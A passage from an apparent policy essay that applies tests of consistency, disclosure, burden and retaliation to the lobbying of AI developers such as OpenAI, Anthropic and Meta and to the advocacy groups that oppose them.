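Meta does better on consistency than its critics might expect. Its political engagement page openly calls for laws that make app stores check users' ages, which is the alliance's main cause. But Meta did not disclose whether it was funding the alliance, which appeared to support these laws independently.

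Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 was public and imposed nothing on anyone. One doubt remains, because Anthropic had supported outside testing but did not ask California to restore the bill's audits. An endorsement is also an easy case for these tests, since a company that agrees with an advocacy group has no reason to investigate or disparage it. Anthropic's good marks are therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a critic who threatened its business.

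OpenAI mostly meets the standard for disclosure in the outside investigation because the investigators were free to tell readers that it could cut their report. But OpenAI later fired three researchers over their contact with one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt. The firings were ordinary discipline if the researchers had leaked secrets, but if they had only discussed safety, OpenAI punished them for talking to someone it had invited in, and other employees will be more careful with the next investigator.

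### Would these tests disarm the companies?

A company might object that it can't compete under rules its opponents ignore. Elon Musk, one of the richest people in the world, was suing OpenAI and had tried to buy it. In the New York primary, Alex Bores's allies outspent Leading the Future. If OpenAI has to reveal every group it helps while Musk can pay critics through intermediaries, he gains an advantage, and voters may hear less from the company that knows the technology best.

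There is a good objection to the rule against crowding out. Nobody can say how much spending is disproportionate, and a company that held back couldn't be sure a rival would do the same. The five tests therefore set no limit on spending. They also allow OpenAI to sue, to subpoena a critic for evidence of funding from Musk, and to argue publicly that a bill is foolish.

Meeting the tests has some disadvantages for a company. An honest label makes an advertisement less persuasive, and a narrow subpoena might miss funding that a broad one would have revealed. But the people misled by a hidden sponsor are usually not the company's opponents. The children's charities that received the coalition's emails had hidden nothing from OpenAI, so Musk's behaviour does not excuse misleading them.

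Frontier developers should arguably be held to a higher standard than other companies. They know things about their models that legislators can't learn elsewhere, including how the models behave before release. Several of their leaders say that the technology could kill very large numbers of people. If they are right, frightening a critic or an employee into silence could do far more harm than an unfair debate about something like taxi regulation. OpenAI has a further reason to meet a higher standard, because a charity controls it and that charity's purpose is supposed to benefit the public.

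Drug makers and chemical companies also have private knowledge of serious dangers, so most of this argument applies to them too. A higher standard for AI developers alone would also leave out the investors behind some of the worst claims about SB 1047. The higher standard makes most sense where private knowledge matters, so OpenAI or Anthropic should meet it when telling a legislature what its models can do or when disciplining someone who has raised a safety concern. The ordinary standard is enough when either company lobbies over tax credits or data centers.

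### Should advocacy groups pass the same tests?

Hodgson and Witte would hold companies and civil-society groups to the same standards. They reject the idea that companies "lobby" while nonprofits "advocate", because it judges conduct by the cause it serves. Their view is persuasive when applied to truthfulness. Nathan Calvin was wrong to say that OpenAI had no legal right to ask for his messages about SB 53, and Tyler Johnston's claim that OpenAI's super PAC appeared to be funding a fake news site went further than his evidence. Both men had much less power than OpenAI, but their readers needed accurate information as much as OpenAI's did.

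Advocates should be held to the test of consistency too. Jim Steyer went from welcoming OpenAI's support to criticising the whole industry in less than three months. He could defend both statements because they were about different measures, but a company that changed its tone so quickly would have to explain itself.

Nonprofits will fail the tests of burden and retaliation less often because they have less power over their targets. A complaint from The Midas Project takes OpenAI's lawyers some time to handle. The same complaint against a single researcher could be as oppressive as a subpoena, and the group should then have to justify it in the same way.

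Disclosure is harder to apply equally to companies and advocacy groups. An AI engineer who gives $200 to a watchdog might lose their job if the group names them, and a company has no comparable members to protect. The Supreme Court protected the NAACP's membership lists for a similar reason. A fair rule would let small donors stay anonymous but require a group to name any institution that provides a large share of its money and any large donor who stands to gain or lose from the policy it is promoting. If such a donor has good reason to fear reprisals, the group could describe the donor's financial interest without naming them.

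METR already does part of this by stating its limits on donations from AI companies' employees, though it could say more about its recent donors. The Future of Life Institute would have to explain who funds the Lightcone Foundation, which appears to be its main donor.
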